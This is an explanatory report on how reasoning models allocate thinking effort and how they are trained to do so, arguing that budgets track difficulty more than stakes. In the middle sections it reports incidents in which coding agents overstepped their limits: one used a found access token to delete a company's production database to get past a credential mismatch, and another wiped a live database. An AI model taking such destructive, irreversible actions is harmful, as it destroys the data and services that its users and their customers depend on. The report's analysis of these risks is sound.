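# Thinking budgets in reasoning models: do they follow the stakes as well as the difficulty?

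## What is a thinking budget, and how does difficulty differ from stakes?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives an answer or takes an action. This reasoning is made up of thinking tokens, each a word or a piece of one. A thinking budget is the amount of reasoning that someone allows, requests or leaves the model to choose for a given task. Thinking takes time and money, so developers have worked hard to fit the budget to the task, mostly by matching it to the task's difficulty. But a mistake on an easy task can do great harm, so a budget based on difficulty may not reflect the stakes.

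In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka uses "reasoning" as a technical label for outputting a trace that works through the question step by step, and advises against taking the word literally. Special markers around the trace let software find the reasoning and hide it from the user, but a model trained without them would probably perform about as well.

The length of the trace matters much more. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced its o1 model in September 2024, reported that o1's performance consistently improved with more time spent thinking. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics questions grew with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens. Each doubling of the tokens therefore improved accuracy by roughly the same amount, but required twice as many extra tokens as the doubling before.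 This is why there is interest in using tokens where they matter most.

Models acquired the habit through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt earns a score, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A computer could check the tasks, by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one or by running tests on a program. A correct attempt earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an especially simple version. The researchers took an existing language model, required it to write a reasoning process followed by a final answer, and applied reinforcement learning. Raschka gives the reward as R_accuracy + R_format, where the second term encouraged the model to put its reasoning between the markers. Although nobody graded the reasoning itself,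 the traces grew steadily longer during training, and at one point the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reviewing its work.

This process reinforced longer thinking because it went with more correct answers. The accuracy reward gave every wrong answer a zero, regardless of how much harm the mistake would do outside training.

The first reasoning models reasoned before every answer. DeepSeek-R1 did so at length even for simple prompts, and it had no built-in way to turn the reasoning off. Hybrid models came next, which could answer with or without reasoning first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, let users switch extended thinking on and off and let developers set a token budget, which the model generally did not use up. Alibaba's Qwen3 had a similar switch. AI companies then added effort levels, such as low, medium and high, which set a general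 amount of work rather than a number of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models offered five or six of them. The latest approach is adaptive thinking, in which the model decides whether to think and for how long. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* lists the feature for Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, among others, and presents it as a replacement for the fixed token budget.

According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude decides how much to think by weighing the complexity of the input and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity*, a survey by Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), similarly defines adaptive reasoning as the ability to allocate effort according to characteristics of the input "such as difficulty and uncertainty". Its formal objective is to maximise P − λC, where P is task performance, C is computational cost and λ is the weight given to that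 cost. One could define P so that a disastrous error lowers it more than a trivial one, but the usual measure is accuracy, which counts all errors equally.

### Agents, steps and tool calls

For a model that only answers questions, this may be good enough, since a person usually reads the answer before acting on it. An agent is a model that takes actions toward a goal. It calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats until the task is complete. A tool call is a structured request that the surrounding software carries out, for example to open a file, run a command or query a database. A step is one decision in the agent's run, and it normally ends in a tool call. A coding agent fixing a bug may search the code, read several files, edit one of them, run the tests and edit again, and each of these takes at least one step.

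Current models can think between tool calls. Anthropic recommends adaptive thinking for long agent runs because the right amount of reasoning varies from step to step. A single run therefore involves many small decisions about how much to think. Most concern steps that the agent could easily repeat or reverse, but a few may concern steps that it could not.

### Three quantities

*Difficulty* is how likely the model is to fail at a task. The usual measure is one minus the pass rate, so a task on which 12 of 16 attempts succeed has a difficulty of 0.25. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) computes it this way for SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 real bug reports from open-source software, using the results of 16 publicly listed systems. Difficulty depends on the model attempting the task, so the same bug report becomes easier as models improve.

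*Stakes* are how much harm follows if the answer or action is wrong. He and colleagues call this consequence and sort tasks into three classes:

- Low: cosmetic, formatting, documentation or log-message errors, which people may see but which corrupt nothing downstream.
- Medium: contained failures of function, such as a wrong return value or a crash in an unusual case.
- High: silent data corruption, a security bypass, irreversible deletion, a faulty migration, or wrong results that other systems consume before anybody notices.

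Stakes depend on the task and where it runs. A more capable model is less likely to botch a migration, but a botched migration does the same damage whichever model is responsible. Stakes are also harder to measure than difficulty. Researchers can measure difficulty by counting passes and failures, whereas the main severity labels used by He and colleagues are a language model's estimates of harm, based on the bug report and its known fix rather than on observed harm. On a sample of 75 tasks, the labels agreed moderately with the majority view of three human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

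*Marginal gain* is how much extra computation raises the chance of getting the task right. It differs from difficulty because extra computation often doesn't help with hard tasks. On 76 of the 300 tasks, all 16 systems failed, so those tasks have the maximum difficulty but a measured gain of zero. Two other tasks, each of difficulty 0.50, had a gain of 1.00: all four of the weakest systems failed them and all four of the strongest succeeded. This comparison is between weaker and stronger systems, so the measured gain reflects ability as well as computation. An easy step that a model already gets right 99 times in 100 can improve by at most one percentage point, however dangerous the step is.

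Four steps that a coding agent might take show that difficulty and stakes can vary independently. "Production" here means the live system that customers depend on, not a copy for testing.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | Reading a file | Deleting a production table |
| **Hard** | Fixing an obscure formatting bug | Migrating live data to a new structure |

A budget set by difficulty alone gives equally difficult steps the same amount of thought, however much their stakes differ. It would give little thought to reading a file or deleting a database table, and much more to fixing a hard formatting bug. This would seldom matter if dangerous tasks were nearly always hard, but He et al. found almost no correlation between danger and difficulty on SWE-bench Lite.

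A well-known example of an easy task with high stakes comes from April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports the founder's account: the agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it encountered a credential mismatch and deleted the database to fix it. The outage lasted more than 30 hours. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab, who works at the database's host, Railway, explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send one short command naming the storage volume to delete. The service ran the command, as it would have for any authenticated script. Neither account gives how long the agent thought beforehand,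 so we can't tell from this case whether more thinking would have saved the data.

The incident shows that the stakes of a command can change while its difficulty stays the same. At the time, a deletion through Railway's programming interface took effect immediately and could not be undone, while the same deletion through its web dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours. Railway has since given the programming interface the same 48-hour window, so a mistaken deletion is now much less serious, though the command is just as easy to write. Railway did recover the data, and the backups, which the founder had believed lost, had only appeared to be unavailable. To judge the stakes of its command, an agent would have needed to know details of the hosting service that even the customer had misunderstood.

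Whether such a step is easy depends on what counts as success. The difficulty is close to zero if success means issuing a valid deletion command, but it may be considerable if success means choosing the right action, which could be stopping to ask. To see that the command was wrong, the agent had to know, or at least suspect, that a running business depended on the volume, and Abdelwahab thinks that agents often lack a correct picture of this. Researchers who score only the command will therefore classify a hard judgement as an easy step.

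Data migration raises a related problem, because benchmarks score the difficulty of whole tasks, and those scores can be a poor guide to the step at which harm occurs. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a developer's report from July 2026 that a Claude Opus 5 agent wiped a live database while repairing the database structure of a personal project. The agent ran a comparison command that needed a disposable database to work in, and gave it the address of the live one. The tool dropped all 22 tables, though the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Repairing a database structure can be intricate, but the step that did the damage was an ordinary-looking command with the wrong address in it.

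### One failure, many costs

Benchmarks count every failure equally. He and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that either introduces an error into the documentation or produces a faulty database migration. The documentation error may confuse users for a while, but the faulty migration can corrupt production data and take weeks to repair. Suppose two agents each complete 90 out of 100 tasks. One fails ten formatting fixes, and the other fails nine formatting fixes and a migration. Both score 90%, but any sensible firm would prefer the first agent.

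Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same complaint about average success rates, which do not separate harmless formatting errors from the deletion of files. They borrow a remedy from aviation and nuclear engineering, where regulators set targets for the probability of catastrophic failures in particular. Their safety score is

1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

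that is, one minus the product of how often the agent breaks a constraint and how bad the breach is on average when it does. Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would come out of any average looking respectable.

Training a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one has the same flaw as the benchmarks. It encourages longer thinking where that raises the chance of success, but adds no incentive where failure would do more harm. Models may still respond to stakes, because they are also trained on a great deal of human writing in which people take more care over dangerous things, and some of that care may carry over. Whether they do think more when more is at risk has to be measured.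 Railway's remedies, which were undo periods and access tokens with narrower powers, offer protection however little the agent thinks.

### The question in testable form

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure the effect of stakes separately from difficulty. The researchers give reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a visible point value on each question and one budget of thinking tokens for the whole exam. In one version, each question has a random value from 1 to 15, regardless of its difficulty or its place in the exam. The researchers count the tokens the model uses on each question and correlate them with the points. Because the values are random, a model that uses more tokens on questions worth more points cannot be doing so merely because those questions are harder.

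Points are an imperfect stand-in for stakes because they reward success, and a wrong answer in an exam destroys nothing. The shared budget also makes the model choose which questions to spend its thinking on, a choice that an agent with a fresh budget at every step may never face. But the same design could be used with an agent by having it consider the same deletion twice, once on a scratch copy and once on the live database, and telling it equally clearly which one it is working on. If the agent chooses correctly equally often in both settings when its thinking is capped at the same length, the two decisions are equally difficult. Any difference in thinking tokens once the cap is removed is then a response to the stakes.

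That experiment would show whether a model's thinking rises with the stakes when difficulty is held fixed, but not whether the extra thinking reduces harm. An agent may think at length about the live database and then delete it anyway. To test whether thinking reduces harm, the researcher would keep the dangerous step the same, vary the amount of thinking, and count the harmful actions, weighted by their severity.

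## How do effort settings and thinking modes work?

An experiment of that kind has to vary how much a model thinks, but developers can't set a number of thinking tokens on the newest Claude models. They can choose an effort level and cap the total length of a response, which is cut off if it exceeds the cap. Within those limits, the model decides whether to think and when to stop.

### Caps, effort levels and the model's own decision

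A hard cap limits the total number of tokens a model can write in reply to one request, including both its thinking and its answer. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the cap as a cutoff that the infrastructure enforces "without changing how the model allocates its thinking budget". A model that hits the cap while still reasoning returns a truncated answer or none, and the customer still pays for the tokens. For this reason, OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when first trying its reasoning models. An agent sends many requests in one run, each with its own cap, so the cap doesn't limit the run as a whole.

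This makes the cap a crude way to control thinking, but it fails fairly safely, because an agent cut off mid-reasoning has not yet issued the tool call it was considering.

The token budget introduced with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a finer control because it applied only to thinking. Anthropic has since withdrawn it, and Claude models from version 4.7 onward reject any request that contains one, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. Anthropic also advises developers to compare effort levels on their own tests rather than convert an old budget into a level.

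Claude Fable 5.2 has five effort levels: low, medium, high (the default), xhigh and max. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems, but less than it would at a higher level. Anthropic calibrated the levels differently for Claude Sonnet 5.5 than for Sonnet 5, so two studies that used "high effort" with different models may have allowed quite different amounts of thinking.

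OpenAI's effort levels run from "none" to "max", and each model supports only some of them. GPT-6.2 Astra does not support "none", so developers can't use that setting to turn off its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a separate "pro" mode, which uses more computation for each answer at the chosen effort level. Google's equivalent of effort is a thinking level, which can be low, medium or high on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes these levels as relative allowances. Google's list of levels for each model does not yet include Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model whose general release Kavukcuoglu announced in October (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

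On Claude, effort affects every token the model writes, including its tool calls as well as its thinking. At lower levels, Claude tends to combine several operations into one call and to act without first explaining its plan. In long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, at low effort. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* adds that effort controls how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies and how far it goes before checking in with the user.

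Raising the effort level therefore changes several things at once, and not all of them make an agent safer. At high effort an agent verifies more, but it also works longer without consulting anyone. It verifies less at low effort, but tends to ask the user for missing information rather than use tokens working it out. Under Anthropic's description, a low-effort agent that meets a credential mismatch might skip the check that would have saved the database, or it might stop and ask what to do.

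The model makes the remaining decision, which is whether to think before a given reply. Anthropic describes thinking on Fable 5.2 as "always on" because developers can't disable it, but the model can still reply without thinking. Current Claude models answer directly when a query is easy enough, though Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply at high effort and above. On many models, developers can influence this decision with an instruction in the prompt, but this doesn't always work. When Anthropic told Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating, it kept thinking at medium effort and above.

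Agents often decide what to do next just after reading the result of a tool call. Anthropic notes that Claude can skip thinking at that point, at any effort level, if the request only processes the result. On Fable 5.2 and several other models, developers can now change the effort level from one message to the next without losing the prompt cache, the stored computation that makes long conversations cheaper. But they have to choose the level before the model responds, and a dangerous command appears only in the response. An agent that has just read an error message may be about to open a file or delete a volume, and the request looks the same in both cases.

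### Complexity and consequences in the makers' guidance

All three companies say that the amount of thinking depends on complexity. Google's models adjust their reasoning to "the complexity of the request", and OpenAI's use fewer tokens for simpler tasks and think harder about complex ones. Anthropic says that a simple factual question, for example, may need no thinking, while a multistep mathematics problem or a tricky debugging task does.

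These short descriptions cover only the behaviour the makers intended, and "complexity" is a vague word. A model could treat the question of whether to delete a customer's data as complex because so much depends on the answer. Experiments are needed to find out how the models actually behave.

Anthropic suggests that a harness, the software that sends requests to the model and carries out its tool calls, could ask the model to think hard on planning steps and tell it to answer directly on "routine confirmations". Most confirmations are formalities that don't need thought. But a confirmation is also often the last step before an action takes effect, and a deletion can look routine in the log. To account for stakes, a harness that follows this advice needs some other way to tell which confirmations could do damage. The risk applies mainly to models other than Fable 5.2, since the instruction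 to answer directly works poorly on that model.

OpenAI's description of high effort comes closer to addressing stakes. It recommends the setting for hard reasoning and also for "high-value tasks where quality and intelligence matters more than latency", and it lists security and code review among the uses of xhigh. A task's value is a reason to think longer that does not depend on difficulty, though it is not quite the same as potential harm. OpenAI describes the model as adjusting its own thinking to complexity, so the developer has to recognise a task's value and choose the setting accordingly.

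Anthropic does address irreversible actions directly, mostly to get the model to check with a person. It warns that without guidance, Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, might delete files, overwrite shared code or post to external services. Its sample instruction has the model consider how reversible an action is and how much impact it could have. The model may take local, reversible actions such as editing files, but should ask before destructive ones such as dropping a database table. The instruction also rules out using destructive actions as a shortcut around an obstacle, which is roughly what the PocketOS agent did.

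Anthropic's advice is stricter for payments. It recommends instructing Claude never to send money itself, even when a person says they have checked and approved the transfer. Claude should prepare the request and leave a person to release it. Anthropic adds that this instruction can't enforce the rule, so a person should approve each call an agent makes to a tool that can move money.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* contains a similar instruction to pause for "a destructive or irreversible action". Another instruction comes closer to asking for more thought. It tells the model to check, before running a command that restarts, deletes or reconfigures something, that the evidence supports that specific action, because a familiar-looking symptom may have an unfamiliar cause. This check depends on what the command does, not on how hard it is to write. But the instruction doesn't mention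 effort levels or thinking tokens, and Anthropic's advice on effort is organised around how demanding the work is. A developer who wants extra thinking before a deletion has to combine the two pieces of guidance.

Instructions like these also depend on the model recognising irreversible actions, which was hard to do on Railway's service.

### How models learn the settings

Writing "low effort" in a prompt has little reliable effect on a model that wasn't trained with that phrase. OpenAI has not published how it trains its effort levels. In gpt-oss, its family of openly downloadable models, the user sets the level with a line in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. Raschka suspects that OpenAI's commercial models work similarly. Several other developers have described their methods in technical reports, and Raschka's comparison of those reports gives a fairly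 clear picture of the options.

The simplest method is imitation. After training Qwen3 to reason, Alibaba added a stage called Thinking Mode Fusion, which used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to reproduce example responses. Some examples contained a full reasoning trace followed by an answer, while others contained an empty trace followed by a short answer. A tag in the prompt indicated which kind to produce. A later round of reinforcement learning strengthened this behavior. Users can include the tag themselves or have the software insert an empty trace at the start of the response, so that the model continues as if its reasoning were finished.

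GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, uses the same device for agents and long conversations. Z.ai fine-tuned it to write a block of reasoning before each response and each tool call, and to reuse earlier blocks in later turns. Thinking is on by default, but Z.ai also trained the model to work with thinking on for one request and off for the next, so a developer can turn it off for any single request. As with Claude's effort levels, whoever chooses the setting must do so before seeing what the model will do.

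Reinforcement learning allows for finer gradations, because the developer can put a price on length. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, accepts any effort value between 0 and 1. During training, the system message stated the value and the reward charged for each token accordingly. The lab has not disclosed the formula, but Raschka's account suggests something like

reward = task score − λ(e) × number of tokens,

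where e is the requested effort and λ(e) is the price per token, which is high when effort is low.

Under a reward of this form, more thinking is worthwhile only if it raises the expected score by more than the token penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and low effort sets a penalty of 0.0001 per token. Another 1,000 tokens then subtract 0.1, so they must raise the chance of success by more than ten percentage points to be worthwhile. With a penalty of 0.00001, they must raise it by more than one point. A step that the model already gets right 99 times in 100 cannot improve by that much, however much harm an error would do.

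DeepSeek trained three versions of DeepSeek V4, one to answer directly, one to think at length ("Think High") and one to think for as long as it could ("Think Max"). Each version had its own length penalty and its own limit on how much text it could work with, with the smallest penalty and the highest limit for Think Max. DeepSeek then combined the versions by distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the behaviour of others. Users select Think Max with an instruction that begins by telling the model to use absolute maximum effort and take no shortcuts. The same instruction would not have the same effect on another model, because the behaviour it selects comes from the training.

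Moonshot's researchers trained Kimi K3 with a harsher penalty. They estimated a token budget for each training problem. On simple problems with checkable answers, a correct response within the budget earned 1 and an incorrect one earned 0, but any response that went over the budget earned −1, even if its answer was right. They trained a max-effort version first, with a relatively generous budget, and then lowered the budget to produce high- and low-effort versions. They did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, then distilled the nine resulting specialists into a single model.

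Because going over the budget earns −1, even an answer that is certain to be wrong scores better. If the model is about to reach its budget with a 30% chance of being right, and a little more thinking would raise that to 95%, it still earns more by answering now (0.3 on average) than by continuing (−1). This is a sensible way to teach brevity on mathematics problems, where a wrong answer harms nobody. But a model that carried this behaviour over to live systems would act on a doubtful conclusion rather than exceed its usual length. It is unknown whether Kimi K3 does this. Moonshot also used a different reward for agent tasks, based partly on learned models of what counts as a good response, and those models could in principle penalise a reckless action.

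The training of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, shows more directly how difficulty affects these budgets. It alternated between phases with and without a token budget, so that the model would become concise but still benefit from long reasoning. Moonshot based each problem's budget on the lengths of the model's own correct attempts, and applied it only once the model's average accuracy on that problem had passed a threshold. On Kimi K2 Thinking, the method cut token use by 25 to 30% with little change in benchmark scores. The training therefore pushes the model to be brief only on problems it can already solve reliably, which would include easy but dangerous steps if the training contained any.

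Some developers also train their models to answer when their reasoning is cut short. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA took complete reasoning traces, cut them off at random points and kept the original final answers. Training on these examples taught the model to go straight from unfinished reasoning to an answer. When a user sets a limit, the software prompts the model to wrap up near that point. If the model keeps reasoning, the software ends the reasoning and has the model continue with its answer. Qwen3 can also answer from unfinished reasoning, although Alibaba says it didn't train the model to do this. The ability appeared after the training stage that mixed thinking and non-thinking examples.

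A hard cap ends the whole response, so an agent takes no action after it. After a Nemotron-style interruption, which ends only the reasoning, the agent may still make a tool call. The model has learned to proceed as if it had finished reasoning, even if the limit arrives while it is still checking which database an address belongs to.

None of the rewards Raschka describes includes a term for the harm a wrong answer would cause. But the reports leave out many details, including most of the exact formulas, so such a term could exist unreported.

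### Reasoning with the thinking switched off

Turning thinking off often moves a model's reasoning into the visible answer instead of removing it, so a non-thinking mode is a less clean comparison for an experiment than it seems. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B with thinking off to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3 used 958 tokens per answer and the older model used 703. Qwen3 also wrote words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" 646 times across all its answers, while the older model never did. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Qwen3 used 4,062 tokens against 1,729, and its accuracy was 24% against 7%. With thinking on, it used more than 11,000 tokens and reached 63%, so the switch still made a clear difference.

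The researchers also had another language model read answers from three Qwen3 models of different sizes. It judged that 92% to 100% of the non-thinking answers, depending on the model and benchmark, contained reasoning in the visible text. Those figures probably overstate the problem, because the prompt in the paper's worked example asks for step-by-step reasoning, and a model that shows its steps may only be doing as the user asked. The stray "wait" is better evidence, because step-by-step working doesn't require a model to interrupt and correct itself.

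Qwen3 is a newer and better model than Qwen2.5, which could explain part of the gap in length and accuracy. Wang and colleagues removed that difference in a further experiment by training three copies of the same base model: one on thinking examples, one on non-thinking examples and one on a mixture. With thinking off, the mixed model averaged 2,971 tokens on MATH500, compared with 430 for the copy trained only on non-thinking examples, and its accuracy was 77% compared with 53%. It used words like "wait" more than 64,000 times. On the AIME problems the effect nearly vanished: the mixed model averaged 854 tokens compared with 583, and used such a word only once. So training on long reasoning can carry over into the non-thinking mode, but the amount varies greatly between problem sets.

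Less reasoning leaked into non-thinking answers when the researchers used more training examples, raised the share of non-thinking ones, and used different questions for the thinking and non-thinking examples. It also helped to teach the model to reason first and to switch modes afterwards, as Alibaba did with Qwen3. A recipe based on these findings cut the average non-thinking answer on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585, and the total number of reflective words in those answers from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy held up in both modes. The researchers suspect that learning to reason interferes with learning when not to, but they did not test that explanation separately.

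The same problem affects models other than Alibaba's. Google warns that when a developer sets the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash to zero, "reasoning-style text might still be present" in its output. Studies of stakes can therefore miss reasoning if they count only the tokens inside the thinking block. For example, a model might spend no more thinking tokens on a production database than on a scratch copy, but write three cautious paragraphs in its visible reply before calling the tool. It is safer to count everything the model writes before it acts.

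### The fate of GPT-5's automatic mode

OpenAI gave GPT-5 an Auto mode so that users would not have to choose an effort level for every request. Raschka calls automatic selection the "holy grail" of this area, but he thinks OpenAI's version was probably "more miss than hit" and disappeared from the interface for that reason. He bases this on his own use of the product, where he could no longer find the option, not on an announcement from OpenAI.

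He expects effort to remain an explicit setting for now, with the harness or a small routing model increasingly choosing it for the user. The router could consider the request, the state of the tools, and the remaining time and tokens, and the user could still overrule it. He doesn't list potential harm, although the state of the tools might show whether an agent is connected to a live database or a copy. Adaptive thinking needs no separate router because the reasoning model makes the choice itself, which it must learn to do in training.

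## How are models trained to decide how long to think?

AI companies have published little about how they train adaptive thinking, but academic researchers have published many methods, including the formulas. Nearly all of these use reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers, and they differ mainly in what they reward. Some reward the model for matching a length the user requests. Others reward it for keeping to a budget it generates itself, for skipping thinking when it can, or for being brief on problems that are easy for it.

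### Learning from a group of attempts

Most of these methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that grades each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. The model makes several rollouts, often 8 or 16, and each one earns a reward. The algorithm then works out each rollout's advantage, for which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, give the formula

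advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Some versions subtract the mean but leave out the division.

Advantages depend only on differences in reward within the group. If all eight attempts earn 1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If seven are right and one is wrong, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65 and each right one gets +0.38. *SEAL* (2026) gives the general rule for right-or-wrong rewards. If k out of G attempts are correct, every wrong attempt gets −√(k/(G − k)), whatever kind of mistake it contains.

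Suppose the reward is

correctness − 0.1 × pass rate × length in thousands of tokens,

where correctness is 1 or 0 and the pass rate is the share of the eight attempts that are correct. On an easy task, all eight are correct, so the pass rate is 1. An attempt of 200 tokens earns 1 − 0.1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.98, and an attempt of 1,000 tokens earns 0.90. Length is now the only thing left to learn from. If four attempts have each length, the mean is 0.94, the standard deviation is 0.04, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Four right and four wrong answers would produce the same advantages, so the division has made a small saving in tokens count as much as getting the answer right.

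On a hard task, where only one attempt in eight succeeds, the length penalty for 1,000 tokens is just 0.0125. The successful attempt scores 0.9875 at 1,000 tokens and would have scored 0.9975 at 200. Each failed attempt scores slightly below zero. The model therefore learns almost entirely from whether its attempts succeed, rather than from their length. *Think in Blocks* (2025) uses a similar length penalty, which grows as accuracy rises.

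This simplified reward also penalizes wrong answers for their length, which can make training collapse. Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model with a bonus for short correct answers and a penalty for wrong ones that depended on their length. Even with the penalty weighted at a thirtieth of the bonus, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 88.8% to 65.8% over 1,200 training steps, and the average response shrank from 5,553 tokens to 901. Without the penalty, one run stayed fairly stable, but another with a different random start still collapsed.

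### Keeping to a requested length

The most direct approach is to train a model to follow instructions about length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction to think for a stated number of tokens to each of 40,000 mathematics problems, and chose the number at random between 100 and 4,000. Their technique, length-controlled policy optimization, uses the reward

correctness − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|.

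Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. The resulting model, L1-Exact, came within about 3% of the requested length on average in mathematics, but missed by 20% to 40% in other subjects. It was about one percentage point less accurate than a comparable model trained without length control.

A second version, L1-Max, treats the request as a ceiling. Its reward is

correctness × clip(α × (requested length − actual length) + 0.5, 0, 1),

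where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1 and α sets how much each token counts. A correct answer exactly at the ceiling earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more, and a wrong answer earns nothing. L1-Max used fewer tokens on easier problems and often beat L1-Exact with as few as half the tokens. The makers of at least one released model have adopted both rewards, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025).

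With L1-Exact, the user sets how long the model thinks. Because the requested lengths were random, the training did not link long thinking to hard problems, and it rewarded the model for thinking at length about an easy problem when told to. A user who knows that an easy step is dangerous could therefore request long thinking for it. L1-Max would be less suitable because its reward favours finishing well below the maximum length.

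### Announcing a budget first

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SelfBudgeter*, trained a model to choose the number itself. It first writes a budget in tokens, then a solution of about that length. Reinforcement learning alone often taught it only the new format, so the researchers began by fine-tuning it on 3,630 correct solutions, each labelled with its own length. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a reply in the wrong format earned a fixed minimum, and any other reply earned

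budget penalty + length-match score.

The budget penalty applies only if the starting model had answered the problem correctly and the announced budget exceeds the length of that answer.

The length-match score compares the actual length ℓ with the announced budget b. If they differ by more than a set fraction α of the budget, the score drops to its minimum. Otherwise it is

s_min + (s_max − s_min) × ½ × [1 + cos(π × |ℓ − b_best| / (2αb))],

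which is highest when ℓ equals b_best. For a correct answer, b_best is the short end of the permitted range, (1 − α)b. For a wrong answer it is the long end, (1 + α)b, because more reasoning might have led to the right answer. The researchers chose the constants so that a correct answer in the right format always outscores a wrong one.

This cut the average response length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 61% across three mathematics tests. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 73% to 84%. On the much harder AIME 2025, the model used 4,288 tokens instead of 14,444, and accuracy fell from 22.2% to 21.1%.

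An announced budget is useful because a person or program can see the number before the solution begins, and users can fill in a larger one themselves. If they don't, the model has learned to announce no more than it needed before on problems it had already solved. If its training included a simple deletion that the starting model got right, announcing a larger budget than the starting model needed for that deletion would incur the penalty.

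### Choosing whether to think at all

Other methods teach a model to choose between thinking and answering at once. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, first ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH500 in both modes. On the three easiest of the five difficulty levels, it was about as accurate without thinking. The researchers then trained models to skip thinking as often as possible without losing accuracy, using

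advantage = δ (if the attempt skips thinking) + correctness − the starting model's pass rate on that problem.

The researchers set δ, the bonus for skipping thinking, to 0.05. Training then favours skipping when accuracy without thinking is less than five percentage points below both the model's accuracy with thinking and the starting model's accuracy. A reasoning model almost never skips thinking by default, so the researchers made half of the training attempts skip it.

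On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, AdaptThink cut the average response length by 53% and raised average accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. The model skipped thinking on 87% of GSM8K problems, 77% of MATH500 problems and 40% of AIME 2024 problems. With δ at 0.1, it skipped thinking on 84% of the AIME problems, and its average accuracy fell to half a percentage point below the original model's.

Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, used a simpler reward:

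- 1 for a correct answer without long thinking
- 1 − γ for a correct answer after long thinking
- −1 for a wrong answer in either mode

The constant γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for thinking. If γ were 0.1 and thinking always led to the right answer, thinking would bring a higher average reward only where the short mode failed more than 5% of the time.

The model's first token sets whether it thinks at length or answers briefly, and hundreds or thousands of other tokens follow. Ordinary GRPO gives that first token so little weight, especially in long responses, that the model can settle into one mode early in training. Fang and colleagues therefore gave the choice of mode its own weight in the training objective. Their model thought at length on every AIME 2024 problem, 52% of MATH500 problems and 13% of GSM8K problems. Thinking less came with lower accuracy on MATH500,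 at 81.8% compared with 86.1% for the reasoning model they started from.

*When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines the choice of whether to think with control over length. A correct answer earns a bonus, which is largest if the model skips thinking. If the model does think, the bonus shrinks with each token, and shrinks faster on problems that the starting model usually solved. The paper compares the three methods on AIME 2024, counting a problem as solved if any of three attempts was right. The starting model solved 46.0% with 14,195 tokens per response, AdaptThink 44.7% with 5,806, Thinkless 46.7% with 11,023, and When2Think 56.0% with 10,236. The test has only 30 problems and scores varied by several points between runs, so the differences in accuracy among the starting model, AdaptThink and Thinkless mean little, but the differences in length are much clearer.

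An agent faces this choice at every step. *AdaptR1* (2026) describes giving a question-answering agent a bonus for each step it takes without thinking, provided the final answer is good enough. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) describes training agents to think on only some turns while preserving their performance on the task. Both methods are designed to skip thinking wherever the task succeeds without it.

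### Penalties that depend on difficulty

A plain length penalty deducts the same amount of reward per token for every problem. In the version given in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a correct answer earns a reward of 1 − γ × length and a wrong one earns 0. Hard problems usually need longer solutions, so correct answers to them lose the most reward.

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, replaced this with a powered length penalty. A wrong answer still earns 0, but a correct one earns

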